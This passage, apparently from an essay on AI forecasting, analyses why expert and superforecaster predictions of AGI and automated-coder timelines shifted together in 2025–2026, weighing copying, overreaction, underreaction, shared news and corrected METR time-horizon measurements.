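The same survey is one of the few that tracked how the same people revised their forecasts. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the groups. But 74% of all participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered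 it by more than a point.

### Why so many forecasts moved together

In 2025, Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland all moved their forecasts to later dates, and in 2026 they moved them to earlier ones. The crowd forecast on the website Metaculus, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford also moved later over 2025, although Todd moved earlier. Nearly all the well-known forecasters who published revisions between January and April 2026 moved earlier. The forecasters used different definitions of AGI, so only the direction of these changes is comparable.

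Forecasters copying one another explains a small part of this. Kokotajlo revised the forecast in August 2025, a day after talking with Greenblatt, whose view Kokotajlo recommended. A year later, Kokotajlo's evidence suggested that coding uplift was doubling every 3.6 months, but Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's views. In the simple uplift calculation, using the longer doubling time moves the forecast date for the Automated Coder six months later.

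If copying were the main cause, the forecasts should have converged, but Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder were a little over two years apart in January 2026 and still about two years apart in August. Deferring to others also isn't necessarily a mistake, because an average of several people's estimates is often more accurate than most of the individual estimates.

Greenblatt's forecast returned almost exactly to its starting point, but this is only weak evidence of overreaction. People who overreact move too far and have to come back, but a Bayesian's next revision is also about as likely to reverse the last one as to continue it. If people who overreact reverse themselves three times in four, a reversal is only 1.5 times as likely from them as from a Bayesian. Kokotajlo and Lifland also reversed themselves, but this adds little evidence because all three were responding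 to the same models.

Kokotajlo's full record looks more like underreaction. His median moved later four times in a row from February 2025 to January 2026, then earlier in April, August and November 2026. If each direction were equally likely every time, the chance of at most one change of direction in seven moves would be about 11%. This is suggestive at most, partly because the size of some moves depends on how one reads phrases like "around 2030", and because a median date should drift slightly later whenever time passes without the event.

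In December 2025 Kokotajlo mentioned private information that pointed to earlier dates and correctly predicted that the next revision would be in that direction, but left the median unchanged. By conservation of expected evidence, this was consistent only if Kokotajlo thought a probable small move to an earlier date was balanced by an unlikely large move to a later one.

The evidence best fits the explanation that forecasters were responding to the same news. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo listed developments that would lead him to move the forecast dates earlier, including benchmark trends continuing at the same pace and AI revenue growing at least fourfold in 2026. By April, the benchmark trend had continued, Anthropic's revenue was still growing about tenfold a year, and Kokotajlo had moved the dates earlier, as he said he would. He hadn't said how far he would move them, so the list can't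 show whether he moved them by the right amount.

Some of the news also came from correcting old measurements. METR's new tasks had shortened the measured doubling time even though the models had not changed. In August 2025 Greenblatt estimated that year's doubling time at about 135 days (roughly four and a half months), and in 2026, with revised scores and later models, at about three and a half months. Forecasters who pushed their predicted dates back in 2025 were partly responding to scores that made the newest models look weaker than they were. Many of these forecasters relied on METR's time horizons, so the same error affected their forecasts, and later the same correction did too.
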